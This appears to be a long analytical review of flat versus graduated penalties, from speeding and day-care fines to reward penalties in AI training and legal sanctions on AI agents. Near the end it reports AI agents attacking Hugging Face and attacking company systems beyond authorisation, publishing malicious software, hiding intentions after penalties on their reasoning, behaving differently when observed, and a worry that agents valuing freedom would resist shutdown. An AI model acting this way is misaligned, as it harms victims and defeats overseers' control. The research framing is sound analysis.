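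Ignorance of the steps explains little of this. In a 2013 survey of about 1,000 drivers, roughly half correctly located each of the five steps they were asked about. Nearly three quarters admitted speeding, and 85% of those said they would drive slightly below a step. This is difficult because a speedometer may legally show 130 when the car is going only 115, and only about a third of drivers knew the tolerance rule exactly.

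Traxler and colleagues also suspect that many speeders underestimate the risk of a ticket. Drivers who expect to be caught would then stay just below the speeds at which the fine rises, while the rest drive as fast as they like, including just above those speeds. The fastest drivers already risk a driving ban, so another 80 euros may matter little to them.

The clusters show that some drivers respond to steps, but not how the same drivers would respond to a graduated or flat fine. The 2009 reform allows a comparison between two schedules, but both are stepped. After the reform, the share of all measured vehicles going more than 20 km/h over the limit fell from 3.0% to 2.3%, and the cluster just below that step grew, as the theory predicts. However, no group of drivers kept the same fines for comparison, and drivers in the 2013 survey still expected fines close to the old ones. Both facts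 make it less certain that the higher fines caused the drop.

### A simple schedule or an accurate one

A stepped fine stays the same as speed increases within a band and rises sharply at the next band, although the harm presumably rises smoothly. For optimal deterrence, a fine that rises smoothly with the harm is better if drivers understand it. Traxler and colleagues calculated how many drivers would have to stop paying attention to such a fine for a stepped fine to become the better choice.

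They compared Germany's stepped fine with a linear fine of about the same average steepness, assuming that every driver either responds rationally to fines or ignores them. Among drivers measured at 128 km/h or more, they counted those in the two clusters as rational and the remaining 66% as inattentive.

Under the linear fine, each driver who keeps paying attention moves to the socially best speed, for an average gain of about 85 units of welfare. Each one who stops paying attention speeds up, for an average loss of about 157. If λ is the share of inattentive drivers under the linear fine, that fine is better when

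85(1 − λ) > 157(λ − 0.66),

or when λ is below about 78%. The linear fine is therefore better if it makes at most 12% of these drivers inattentive, in addition to the 66% who already are.

This calculation is about a fine that nobody in the study faced. It also probably overstates how many drivers ignore the steps, because a driver who knows the fines may misjudge his speed or value speed more than avoiding the fine. If everyone paid attention to the steps, the linear fine could lose the attention of up to 35% of drivers and still be better.

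A linear fine may be no harder to understand than a stepped one. According to a statement from the University of Portsmouth, where Wohlschlegel worked, Dutch fines add an amount such as 10 euros for each extra km/h, and they work only if enough drivers understand them. One price per km/h seems easier to remember than ten bands. A fine that also varied with weather and traffic would match the harm more closely, but few drivers could keep track of it.

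In the calculation, a driver who would otherwise go 154 km/h slows to 132 under the linear fine, which is still far above the limit of 100. The calculation therefore provides little evidence about complete deterrence.

### What drivers learn from a ticket

Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, studied drivers who did not know the speed at which fines began. Cameras in Ricany, a town near Prague, recorded 26 million trips by more than 1.3 million cars between 2014 and 2018. The posted limit was 50 km/h on four roads and 40 on the fifth, but the police ticketed only cars going at least 14 km/h over it and never announced this threshold. The fine was about 39 dollars, rising to 82 for cars measured at 23 km/h or more over the limit. Repeat offences did not increase the fine.

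Dušek and Traxler compared cars whose highest speed over four months was just above the hidden threshold with cars just below it. The two groups had driven almost identically, but only the first usually got a ticket, so any later difference between them is probably due to the ticket. (Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.)

After drivers received a speeding ticket, the share of their trips above the posted limit fell from 30% to about 20%, and the share fast enough for another ticket fell by 70%. The effect was immediate and had not faded two years later. A fully informed rational driver would not have reacted, because the next violation cost the same as before. The ticket must therefore have changed what drivers believed about the risk.

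Dušek and Traxler distinguish two ways of learning from a ticket. Suppose a driver gets one for going 66 in a 50 zone. If he learns in a fine-grained way, he concludes that speeds near 66 are risky, tries 62, gets no ticket, and gradually discovers that fines start at 64. If he learns coarsely, he concludes that any speed above 50 is risky and slows down so much that he never finds the hidden threshold.

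Most drivers learned coarsely. Trips at 7 to 14 km/h over the posted limit, which never brought a ticket, fell by roughly half, about as much as trips at 14 to 21 over. Most of the missing trips reappeared just below the posted limit. No cluster formed below the hidden threshold, even among local cars that passed the cameras often. The lack of a cluster is weaker evidence of coarse learning, because the cameras measured average speed over several hundred metres, and an exact average is hard to hit. No cluster formed below the higher fine's threshold either, although that threshold was public.

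Drivers who later got a second ticket were an exception. They had slowed down only a little after the first, as fine-grained learners would.

A graduated fine that stays just above the driver's gain at every speed works as intended only if he knows roughly what the fine is at each speed, and occasional tickets don't teach most drivers that. But this coarse learning also lets an enforcer forgive small errors without encouraging deliberate speeding. The police in Ricany ignored anyone up to 14 km/h over the limit, yet drivers who got a ticket slowed to below the posted limit. Dušek and Traxler conclude that keeping such a threshold secret can improve compliance. They compared getting a ticket with not getting one, so their study doesn't show whether a graduated schedule would have worked better or worse.

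### A flat fine in Bogotá

Ferro (2026), in *Behavioral responses to fines*, reports a similar study from Bogotá, where each speeding ticket carries a flat fine of about 80 hours' pay at the minimum wage, however many tickets the owner already has. The posted limit is 50 km/h, but the authorities again issue tickets only from a higher, secret speed.

Vehicle speeds in Bogotá clustered just below the posted limit, with no cluster just below the secret threshold. This fits the theory that a flat fine produces a cluster at the point where drivers believe it starts, and suggests that drivers had not discovered the tolerance.

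Ferro compared vehicles just above and just below the secret threshold, using data on more than 136,000 vehicles caught speeding by cameras in 2024. A ticket reduced by 77% the chance that a vehicle would be recorded at 50 to 60 km/h within six months. The comparison is less clean than the one in Ricany. Crossing the threshold raised the chance of a ticket by only about 27 percentage points, because many photographs were too poor to use. Motorcycles were also less common just above the threshold than just below it.

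Bogotá's cameras are easy to see, so drivers can slow down for them and speed elsewhere. Ferro therefore looked at crashes across the city as well, and found no significant change. But the estimate can't rule out a large effect in either direction, because the margin of error on the effect of a ticket is about 2.6 percentage points, and only about 3.6% of vehicles without a ticket crashed.

Among vehicles worth less than the median, a ticket did not significantly reduce speeding, and crashes rose. Among more expensive vehicles, speeding and crashes both fell. Ferro suggests that a flat fine seems unfair to poorer drivers, who respond by rejecting the rule, but he infers this from the price of the vehicle. The size of the effects is also hard to believe, since the estimated fall in crashes for expensive vehicles is 3.9 percentage points, but only 1.5% of those without a ticket crashed. Because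 everyone faces the same fine, the study cannot show whether a lower or graduated fine would work better.

### Whether a larger penalty adds anything

Dušek and Traxler used the step from 39 to 82 dollars in Ricany to compare the effects of smaller and larger fines. They found no significant extra effect of the larger fine, except when traffic was light enough for fast driving. This fits coarse learning, since a driver who already avoids all speeding after a small fine cannot improve much after a large one. But the comparison could have missed a moderate difference, because it covered only about 16,000 cars, compared with 225,000 for the effect of getting any ticket.

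Other studies have found that severity matters. Dušek and Traxler describe Hansen's 2015 study of drunk driving, which also used two thresholds. Drivers whose blood alcohol was just above the first threshold, where sanctions begin, were 17% less likely to reoffend over four years than those just below it. Drivers just above the second threshold, where the heavier punishment for aggravated drunk driving begins, also reoffended less than those just below it.

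Part of the effect at the first threshold may come from the higher penalties a convicted driver faces next time. At the second, the penalties for future offences were the same on both sides, so the extra effect must have another cause. It appeared only after more than three years, when temporary measures such as licence suspensions could no longer explain it. Hansen's second threshold allows a direct comparison of two levels of punishment, but like the step in Ricany, it shows only how people behave after they have been punished, not how a steeper schedule affects people who have never been caught.

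Dušek and Traxler also cite Goncalves and Mello, who found that drivers given a lenient fine reoffended more often than those given a harsher one. According to Ferro, Kaila found that in Finland, where fines depend on income, only much higher fines reduced repeat offences, and only for a short time.

A larger fine may also change how likely people think they are to be caught again. Friehe, Langenbach and Mungan (2023) tested this in *Does the Severity of Sanctions Influence Learning about Enforcement Policy?*, using a laboratory game in which players could take from others at an unknown risk of detection. The severity of the punishment affected what players concluded about that risk. This makes the expected penalty harder to control, because changing the fine can also change the probability that people multiply it by.

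### Fines for late parents

A new fine can increase the behaviour it penalises. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with their children. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late, which they removed at the start of week 17. The other four never had a fine.

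| Weeks | Late arrivals per week, fined centres | Late arrivals per week, other centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, with the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, with the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals more than doubled at the fined centres and stayed high after the fine ended. At the other centres they hardly changed.

Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that parents learned from the fine how the centre would punish lateness. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could imagine a serious consequence, such as the centre refusing to keep their child. Suppose a parent thought each late arrival carried a 1% chance of losing a place worth 2,000 shekels to her. Her expected penalty was 20 shekels. If she concludes from the fine that nothing worse will happen, her expected penalty falls to 10 shekels, the amount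 of the fine, and then to zero after the fine ends. On this explanation, a rational parent should come late more often, and the deterrence condition still holds.

A rival explanation is that the fine weakened a moral motive. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now felt they were paying for a service, and the guilt did not return when the fine ended. In Cooter's terms, the centres meant the fine as a sanction, but the parents treated it as a price. Both explanations predict that lateness will stay high after the fine ends, so the experiment cannot easily separate them.

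Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment compares a small flat fine with no formal fine, so it doesn't test one schedule of fines against another. The weekly counts also don't record how late each parent was, so they can't show whether parents who were already more than ten minutes late stayed away longer because further delay didn't increase the fine. They don't claim that every fine makes more parents come late, and they expect that a very large one would have stopped parents from coming late.

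Later evidence suggests that the effect is not general. When other researchers described the day-care situation in an online survey, respondents said that a fine would make them late less often, and their answers returned to where they had started once the fine ended. The answers gave little support to either explanation. However, what people say about an imagined fine is weak evidence of how they would respond to a real one.

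Lateness fell when a French city fined late parents in its municipal day-care centres, the opposite of the result in Haifa. The French fine was graduated, rising with the length of the delay and with the parents' income. The city also involved parents in planning the scheme, explained that lateness was a burden on staff, and kept the option of excluding a child as a last resort. These parents knew they could face something worse than a fine, which fits Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation. The graduated fine may have helped too, but the city did too many things at once to tell.

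## Penalties built into an AI system's objective

The designer of an AI system can put a penalty into the system's objective, the quantity it is built to maximise, whereas a fine has to work on a driver who already has his own reasons to speed. The system's wealth doesn't limit the size of such a penalty, and detection is certain if the program that computes the objective can observe every violation. The designer still has to decide how large the penalty should be, and whether it should rise gradually from zero or jump as soon as the system exceeds the limit.

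The effect of a penalty depends on the kind of system. A planner predicts the results of many possible plans, subtracts the penalty from the value of each, and carries out the plan with the highest score. It weighs gain against penalty, as the driver does in the theory.

In reinforcement learning, the system tries many actions during training. A program gives each attempt a reward, and an algorithm changes the system so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more common. A penalty lowers the reward for some attempts, which changes what the system learns. Once training ends, the system may keep to a limit without comparing the gain from breaking it with the penalty. It may also keep breaking the limit, even if obeying would have earned more reward, because it didn't try obeying often enough during training to learn this.

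### Why the gain needs a ceiling

An early proposal for a penalty of this kind is in Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They wanted a powerful AI to pursue a simple goal, such as making paperclips, without changing much else in the world. They gave it the utility function

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the goal, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts.

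Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper bound on u but none on R, so that the AI would not accept a large penalty in exchange for an even larger gain. Suppose it can make 1,000 paperclips in a workshop, with an impact of 1, or seize the world's factories and make a trillion, with an impact of a million. If u is simply the number of paperclips, the AI seizes the factories whenever μ is below a million. If μ is higher, the workshop also scores below zero and the AI makes nothing, so no value of μ leads it to choose the workshop. If u stops rising at 1,000 paperclips, the AI chooses the workshop for any μ between 0 and 1,000. Armstrong and Levinstein add that the AI should be able to get close to the maximum of u fairly easily, since otherwise it could still gain a lot from a larger impact.

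Defining R is harder. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. In one version, they describe the world by billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai. R is then the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. But two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so this R cannot exceed 1 and the penalty cannot exceed μ. As with a flat fine, the designer therefore has to base μ on the largest possible gain, and can do so only because u is bounded.

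### The same penalty in a planner and in training

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, gave the same requirement to both kinds of system, which controlled heating and ventilation in simulated commercial buildings. The systems had to keep every zone within a comfortable temperature range while using as little energy and emitting as little carbon as possible.

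The planner chose new settings every five minutes, with a penalty proportional to how far each zone would stray outside the range. As the slope condition predicts, it complied once the weight on the penalty exceeded what a small violation would save. With a weight of 10,000 or more, it scored within 0.2% of a planner that ruled out violations altogether. With a weight of 3,000, it allowed six times as much discomfort to save 3% on energy and carbon. With a weight of 1,000, it disregarded comfort almost entirely.

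These figures come from 30 training scenarios. In 48 unfamiliar buildings, the planner with a weight of 10,000 scored 3.9% worse than the one that ruled out violations, because complying in some of them required giving up more than in training. An enforcer who tailors a graduated fine to one driver has the same problem when a second driver gains more from speeding.

The other system was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Its fixed penalty for discomfort was almost four times what violations saved in the training scenarios, so a rational agent would have complied, but the network did not learn to. Chen and colleagues suspect that it failed because all the zones in a building shared a single reward at each step, which made it hard for the training algorithm to identify which zone's settings had caused the discomfort.

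### Adjusting the weight during training

In one common form of constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses how much violation to tolerate on average, and the training algorithm searches for a weight that achieves it. After each round of training, the weight λ changes to

λ + η(c − c_max),

where c is the average violation in that round, c_max is the tolerated level, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises while violations are too common and falls when they are rarer than they need to be.

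The police could set a linear speeding fine in the same way, without knowing what drivers gain, by raising the rate after every week in which the average speed over the limit was above their target. For the driver whose gain is 10x − x²/4, a target of 1 mile per hour over the limit would bring the rate to 9.50 dollars, and a target of zero would bring it to 10.

Chen and colleagues compared this method with a fixed penalty and with a filter. The filter used a model of the building to predict which actions would break the requirement, and replaced each of them with the nearest action that would not. The table gives average losses per step, in thousandths, after 3 million training steps.

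| Method | Total loss | Loss from discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 47.1 | 21.2 |
| Adjusted penalty | 28.0 | 1.6 |
| Filter | 57.2 | 0.13 |

The adjusted penalty gave the best overall result, though each figure is the average of only two runs. The weight rose from 1 to 50 in one run and to 61 in the other, but discomfort was still about five times the tolerated level of 0.3. The method also limits only the average, so the system can break the requirement badly at one step if it complies at enough others. A designer who wants no violations would do better with the filter, if a good enough model exists. But the filter's energy and carbon losses grew late in training, for reasons that Chen and colleagues could not identify.

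Starting with a very large weight also has drawbacks. *CSPO* (2026) notes that large weights can make reinforcement learning updates noisier and the resulting behaviour too cautious.

### Jumps and graduated penalties as training signals

Many developers train language models by having the model attempt the same task several times. The algorithm then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. In GRPO, a widely used method of this kind, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score the same.

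Suppose a simulated driver learns this way and gains as much from speed as the driver in the earlier sections. Its latest four attempts were at 70, 75, 80 and 85 miles per hour. The table shows its net score in dollars under three fines, the last of which is the graduated fine from Bannalia's theorem.

| Speed | Flat fine of 101 | Linear fine of 10x | Tailored graduated fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | −7.25 | −56.25 | −0.75 |
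| 75 | −1.00 | −100.00 | −1.00 |
| 80 | −7.25 | −156.25 | −7.25 |
| 85 | −26.00 | −225.00 | −26.00 |

All three fines would keep a rational driver at 55. But the flat fine lowers the scores of these four attempts equally, so the one at 75 still scores best and training moves the driver towards that speed. The driver learns to obey only if it happens to try 55, which scores zero and beats all four attempts.

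The linear fine favours slower attempts all the way down to 55. The tailored fine does too, but it makes 70 only 25 cents better than 75, a difference that random variation in the rewards could easily hide. A fine that stays just above the gain is enough to deter a rational agent, but it is a poor training signal for an agent that is still learning, as Zosh and colleagues found with their simulated harvesters.

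Close to the limit, the flat fine gives the clearest signal, because an attempt at 56 scores far worse than one at 55. Under the other two penalties, it scores at most 25 cents worse.

A designer can combine graduated and zero-tolerance penalties by using a penalty that jumps at the limit and then keeps rising. *ScopeIF* (2026) does this when training language models to follow several instructions at once. Suppose one answer follows two instructions perfectly and ignores a third, while another narrowly breaks all three and scores 0.9 on each. An average of the graded scores would favour the second answer, by 0.9 to 0.67. *ScopeIF* therefore adds a jump in reward for following more instructions in full, and uses the graded scores to distinguish degrees of failure.

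A severe penalty for one violation can also weaken the penalties for others. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes this problem in a method for training robots. When a robot breaks a constraint, the method scales down its rewards and its other penalties by the same factor. After a serious violation, marginal deterrence fails because the other penalties vanish and the robot loses nothing more by doing badly on what they cover. The proposed solution is to replace those penalties with rewards for good behaviour, which the robot also loses if it breaks the constraint.

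### Experiments with language models

Limits on the length of answers provide one comparison. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) sets out the formulas for several methods. With truncation, a correct answer earns the full reward up to the length limit and nothing beyond it, which amounts to a flat penalty. The graduated method of Kimi-k1.5, a language model, adds

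0.5 − (L − L_min)/(L_max − L_min)

to the reward for a correct answer of length L. The addition falls steadily from 0.5 for the shortest answers to −0.5 for the longest.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026), truncation made training unstable and caused the model's accuracy on competition mathematics to collapse quickly. Graduated penalties on every answer avoided this collapse but shortened answers slowly.

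*DLER* (2025) attributes part of the loss of accuracy to the training algorithm. Truncation made rewards more variable, especially with tight limits. The average variance was 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. Accuracy fell under GRPO, which scales rewards within each group of attempts. Scaling them across the whole batch of training examples stabilised training and restored accuracy. A jump in the penalty can therefore work, but it seems to require an algorithm that can handle more variable rewards.

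Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made a more direct comparison. They trained a small language model to stop revealing what it knew about 20 chosen subjects. The binary reward was 1 if an answer contained no forbidden phrase and 0 otherwise. The graded reward was

exp(−m/τ),

where m is the number of forbidden phrases and τ sets how lenient the reward is. The table shows how much the model still revealed after 1,500 training steps, with lower scores better.

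| Reward | Filling in blanks | Answering questions | Resisting attempts to extract the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.657 | 0.539 | 0.629 |
| Binary | 0.372 | 0.365 | 0.408 |
| Graded by number | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.417 |
| Weighted by importance | 0.346 | 0.350 | 0.390 |

Zaradoukas and colleagues say that both of their new rewards consistently beat the binary one. But in these final scores, the reward graded by number does slightly worse than the binary one, although the gap is small compared with the variation between subjects. The clear improvement came from a third reward, which penalised phrases more if they were closely related to the subject. It took 500 steps to reach a level that the binary reward took 1,500 steps to reach.

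Of the values of τ tested, 0.5 gave the best results. More lenient rewards did worse, and so did a nearly binary one, which is hard to reconcile with the good performance of the truly binary reward. At 0.5, most of the penalty comes with the first forbidden phrase, which cuts the reward from 1 to 0.14, while the second cuts it to 0.02.

### Penalising actions and rewarding outcomes

An agent rewarded only for success has no reason to follow rules that don't affect success. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, July 2026) adds penalties for individual actions. A program checks every action against fixed rules. An action that breaks a rule gets a penalty, one that fulfils a rule gets a credit, and success at the whole task still earns its own reward. Training starts with a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour so that the agent has examples to learn from.

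The experiments used Qwen3 language models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. Some of the tasks simulated system administration and customer service, with rules such as reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents trained on outcomes alone solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. Adding the penalties and credits reduced violations to almost zero, while success stayed high.

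Li and Shi then used TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which agents type real commands into a computer. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as deleting a database. These are averages over five training runs of a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Tasks solved | Violations per episode | Productive actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 12.2% | 3.71 | about 4 |
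| Outcome and penalty | 9.7% | 0.66 | about 13 |

The difference in tasks solved is within the variation between runs. The agents also took about three times as many productive actions, so they didn't avoid violations by doing less. But both groups failed at most tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much performance a more capable agent would lose by complying.

Penalties can also help an agent learn when every attempt fails. A model with 8 billion parameters could not fix any of the software bugs in another set of tasks, so it learned nothing from the outcome reward. When Li and Shi added penalties and credits, it ran more tests and repeated fewer failed commands, though it still fixed no bugs.

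Li and Shi trained the 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. When they penalised faulty steps and rewarded nothing, success fell to zero in all three training runs. The model could avoid every penalty by not attempting a proof, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula has the same feature, because without u an AI does best by having no impact. When Li and Shi added a credit for progress to the penalty, one run reached full success, but the other two still collapsed.

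The choice of rules also affects what an agent learns. In a test of airline customer service, Li and Shi used general rules that had little to do with success, such as confirming before a risky action, and the agent learned to avoid risky actions altogether. Rules that the task itself required, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not have this effect, but they didn't improve average performance over training on outcomes alone.

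Li and Shi also replaced the fixed rules with a copy of the model that judged violations. The judge caught every violation, and 94% of those it reported were real, but training against it barely reduced violations, which averaged 0.94 per episode, compared with 0.38 under the fixed rules. The model succeeded at none of its tasks with the judge and 33% with the rules. The spread in the 33% figure is what one perfect run and two complete failures would produce, so the advantage in success is uncertain. More generally, penalising a signal that people also use for monitoring can teach a model to hide the conduct instead of stopping it.

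In these experiments, every violation, however harmful, carries the same penalty, so the total penalty rises only with the number of violations. The experiments show that penalties can teach rules, but they don't compare a flat penalty with one that rises with the size of a violation.

### A planner that can break the rules

A planner can grade violations by severity without learning from them. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, December 2025) presents a framework that gives each broken rule a penalty of 1 to 3 points. The framework is meant to let agents break rules in emergencies and to let policymakers simulate people who don't always comply.

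Their main example is a self-driving car in a small simulated city. Its penalty for speeding rises in steps. On roads with a posted limit below 55 mph, the car may exceed the limit by up to 5 mph without a penalty. Beyond that, it gets 1 point for going less than 10 mph over, 2 for 10 to 19 over, and 3 for 20 or more over. It also gets 2 points for ignoring a stop sign and 3 for entering a closed road.

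The planner also counts time. Driving between two neighbouring places takes 15 units at up to 35 miles per hour, 10 units at 36 to 55, and 5 units above that. In emergency mode, the planner looks for the fastest plan and uses penalties only to choose between equally fast ones. In non-emergency mode, it minimises penalties first and then time. For one journey it chose these plans:

| Mode | Plan | Penalty points | Time |
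|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Enters a closed road and speeds on every stretch | 15 | 30 |
| Non-emergency | Takes a longer route and waits for a school bus | 0 | 67 |

In emergency mode, the planner will therefore break a rule to save any amount of time, however small, and raising every penalty tenfold would not change this. In non-emergency mode, it won't accept even one extra penalty point to save an hour. Unlike the rational driver in the theory, who trades time against fines at some rate, this planner has no rate of exchange between them. If it instead added time and penalties together, counting each penalty point as k units of time, it would prefer the legal plan to the other one when k was above 37/15, or about 2.5.

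In Tummala and Inclezan's framework, the penalty for speeding stops rising at 20 miles per hour over the limit, although they say that it increases the further the car exceeds the limit. The emergency plan includes driving at 85 on two roads with limits of 45 and 25. By the framework's figures, driving at 65 would have taken the same time and incurred the same 3 penalty points on each road, so the score gave the planner no reason to choose the lower speed. A further step in the penalty for higher speeds would have given it a reason without making the journey slower.

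For rules that protect people, the designer can set a much higher penalty, such as 50 points, and forbid any plan that incurs it. The car then stops for pedestrians even in an emergency. The ban avoids the trouble with infinite penalties here because the planner treats each plan's result as certain, so there is no doubt about which plans break the rule. But if every available plan would harm someone, the ban leaves the planner with no option. For such cases, Tummala and Inclezan suggest replacing the ban with an instruction to minimise harm to people before considering anything else.

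## Sanctions on deployed AI agents and their developers

A planner weighs penalties because its designer put them in its objective, but a legislature or a stock exchange has to regulate agents that somebody else designed. Its sanctions can work by influencing the agent, the operator who runs it, or the developer who trained it. The deterrence condition has to hold for at least one of them, based on that party's own gains and losses.

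### Agents that count their owners' fines

In *‘Hard AI Crime’*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) make a legal case for deterring the agent itself. Their main example is an AI trader whose only goal is profit. It may learn to manipulate the market, for instance by placing large orders that it intends to cancel. If no human intended or could foresee this, no human is guilty of the crime. The agent isn't guilty either, because it lacks the capacity for moral reasoning that criminal responsibility requires. Nerantzi and Sartor argue that the law can still deter it, because it responds to costs.

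Nerantzi and Sartor consider an agent that maximises expected utility, measured by its user's interests. Critics of Becker object that human offenders seldom reason this way, and that it is wrong to punish people solely to deter crime. Nerantzi and Sartor reply that neither objection applies to a machine that is built to optimise and has no moral rights.

In one example, market manipulation is worth 10 units to an AI trader if undetected and 8 if detected, because detection harms its reputation. Lawful trading is worth 2. With a 20% chance of detection, manipulation has an expected value of 9.6, so the trader manipulates the market. A sanction of 100 units upon detection lowers that expected value to −10.4, so the trader obeys the law.

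Any sanction above 38 would have deterred the trader, because a 20% chance of losing 38 cancels the 7.6 the trader gains from manipulation. If the chance of detection were 5%, manipulation would be worth 4.9 even with the sanction of 100, and the trader would resume it.

Nerantzi and Sartor want to limit the sanction, partly because courts may blame an innocent agent and partly because breaking the law is sometimes justified, for example in an emergency. An agent without moral judgement can only approximate such exceptions, by breaking the law when the benefit outweighs even a stiff sanction. They call this proxy imperfect, and it also conflicts with complete deterrence, since a sanction low enough to allow a justified violation with a large benefit also allows an unjustified one with the same benefit.

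A developer could instead program the trader never to manipulate the market. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that this is feasible, but they see two advantages in treating sanctions as costs. The agent needs only one mechanism for both making money and obeying the law, and it can also handle civil law, where breaking a contract and paying damages is sometimes better for society than performing it. The second advantage matters for optimal deterrence. For a rule that nobody should ever break, a programmed ban avoids the need to estimate the chance of detection.

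The *ai crime* project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law proposes to deter AI agents through a built-in compliance mechanism, and to punish only people who fail to install one or who delegate to agents carelessly.

### What an agent would have to value

Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents do not value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. Developers might be able to build agents that value these things, but this would create new dangers. An agent that cares about its own money has a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and one that cares about its freedom has a reason to resist being shut down. Shutdown is one of the main ways to stop an agent from doing harm.

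The first danger doesn't arise for Nerantzi and Sartor's trader, which owns nothing. It maximises its owner's profit, so a fine on the owner counts as a loss. But the fine deters the trader only if it has information about the fine, estimates the risk correctly and maximises profit after fines. If the developer trained it on daily trading profits and fines arrive two years later, they have no effect on the trader until someone changes its objective. The law therefore has to influence the owner or the developer first.

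Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. Many human agents cause harm because they put their own interests first, but AI agents often cause it because they cannot do the task. For example, a customer-service agent may misstate a company's policy when it meets an unfamiliar case. No penalty can deter an error that the agent doesn't recognise, although a penalty on the company may lead it to test the agent more carefully. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite a 2024 Canadian case in which the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

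In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch show that a coherent case can be made for punishing AI systems, and that punishment could have some deterrent effect. But they conclude that punishing AI systems is not justified, because it might be costly and would require radical changes to the law. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, and perhaps broader civil liability.

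### The incidents of 2026

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compares theories of crime with 18 incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke rules. In the largest, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In another, an Anthropic model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed.

Lemieux and Abouzeid found nothing in the records that fits classical deterrence, which requires an offender to anticipate a sanction. In one case, an agent compared options and changed tactics much as a rational offender would. But the agents bore none of the consequences, which fell on developers, their partners and the victims.

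This is a serious problem for anyone who expects existing agents to respond to legal penalties. It is weaker evidence against Nerantzi and Sartor's proposal to build agents that take sanctions into account, because none of the incidents involved such an agent. The records also cover only violations that somebody noticed and disclosed, so they would not include an agent that planned an attack and then abandoned it for fear of a sanction. Some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but in the refusal that Lemieux and Abouzeid quote, the agent calls the attack unethical and does not mention a penalty.

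Some evidence suggests that agents respond to being watched. In follow-up experiments, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that outside observers would not see its answers. Lemieux and Abouzeid count this as partial support for the theory that offenders respond to the risk they perceive, but call its direction ambiguous. The model was less candid when observed, which doesn't show that observation improved its behavior.

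They also discuss restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to a sanction by changing how they offend instead of stopping. They find the closest parallel in training experiments where models penalised for suspicious reasoning learned to hide their intentions while continuing to misbehave. They warn that Nerantzi and Sartor's proposal could have the same effect if training penalties are the only sanction and developers don't keep what they penalise separate from what they monitor.

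Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real company's systems but took its access as permission to attack them. When researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked significantly less often, even though it faced no penalty. For such an agent, stating the limit plainly may matter more than the size of the penalty.

### Experiments with language-model agents

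If language-model agents behave like Becker's offenders, they should obey a rule more often as the penalty becomes larger or more likely, and the rule's wording should not matter. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) uses these predictions to test deterrence against rival theories, such as one based on social norms. It notes that earlier work had not systematically tested whether any of these theories describes language models.

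*PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents could join an institution that punished free riders or one that did not. Reasoning models systematically chose the institution without punishment and exploited it, while agents based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, joined the one with punishment and cooperated. The punishment could not deter the reasoning models because they were free to avoid it. Agents cannot opt out of an authority whose rules apply to everyone, but a website that penalises agents may lose them to one that does not.

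In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents decided how much to contribute to their group and could then pay to punish each other. Adding the punishment stage lowered cooperation, partly because the smaller models punished high contributors. For each extra unit an agent contributed, the punishment it received rose by 0.62 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.54 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.41 with a 14-billion-parameter model. A 32-billion-parameter model punished low contributors instead.

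The experimenters also varied the sanction's name, calling it a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment. They concluded that the sanction's cost, not its name, caused the fall in cooperation. This fits Becker better than it fits the idea that a fine changes an act's moral meaning, which was one explanation for the late parents in Haifa. But a penalty that falls mainly on those who contribute most gives agents a reason to contribute less, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to a well-aimed fine.

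Both experiments compare punishment with no punishment, so they cannot show whether a flat or a graduated penalty works better on language models. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) comes closer to the question by studying a penalty with a tolerance. In its simulated market, a merchant loses reputation when buyers complain too often. The tolerance is set somewhat above the rate at which honest merchants attract false complaints, so a rational liar can lie just often enough to stay within it. The share of false claims that goes unpunished is

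f = m · a / (d − a),

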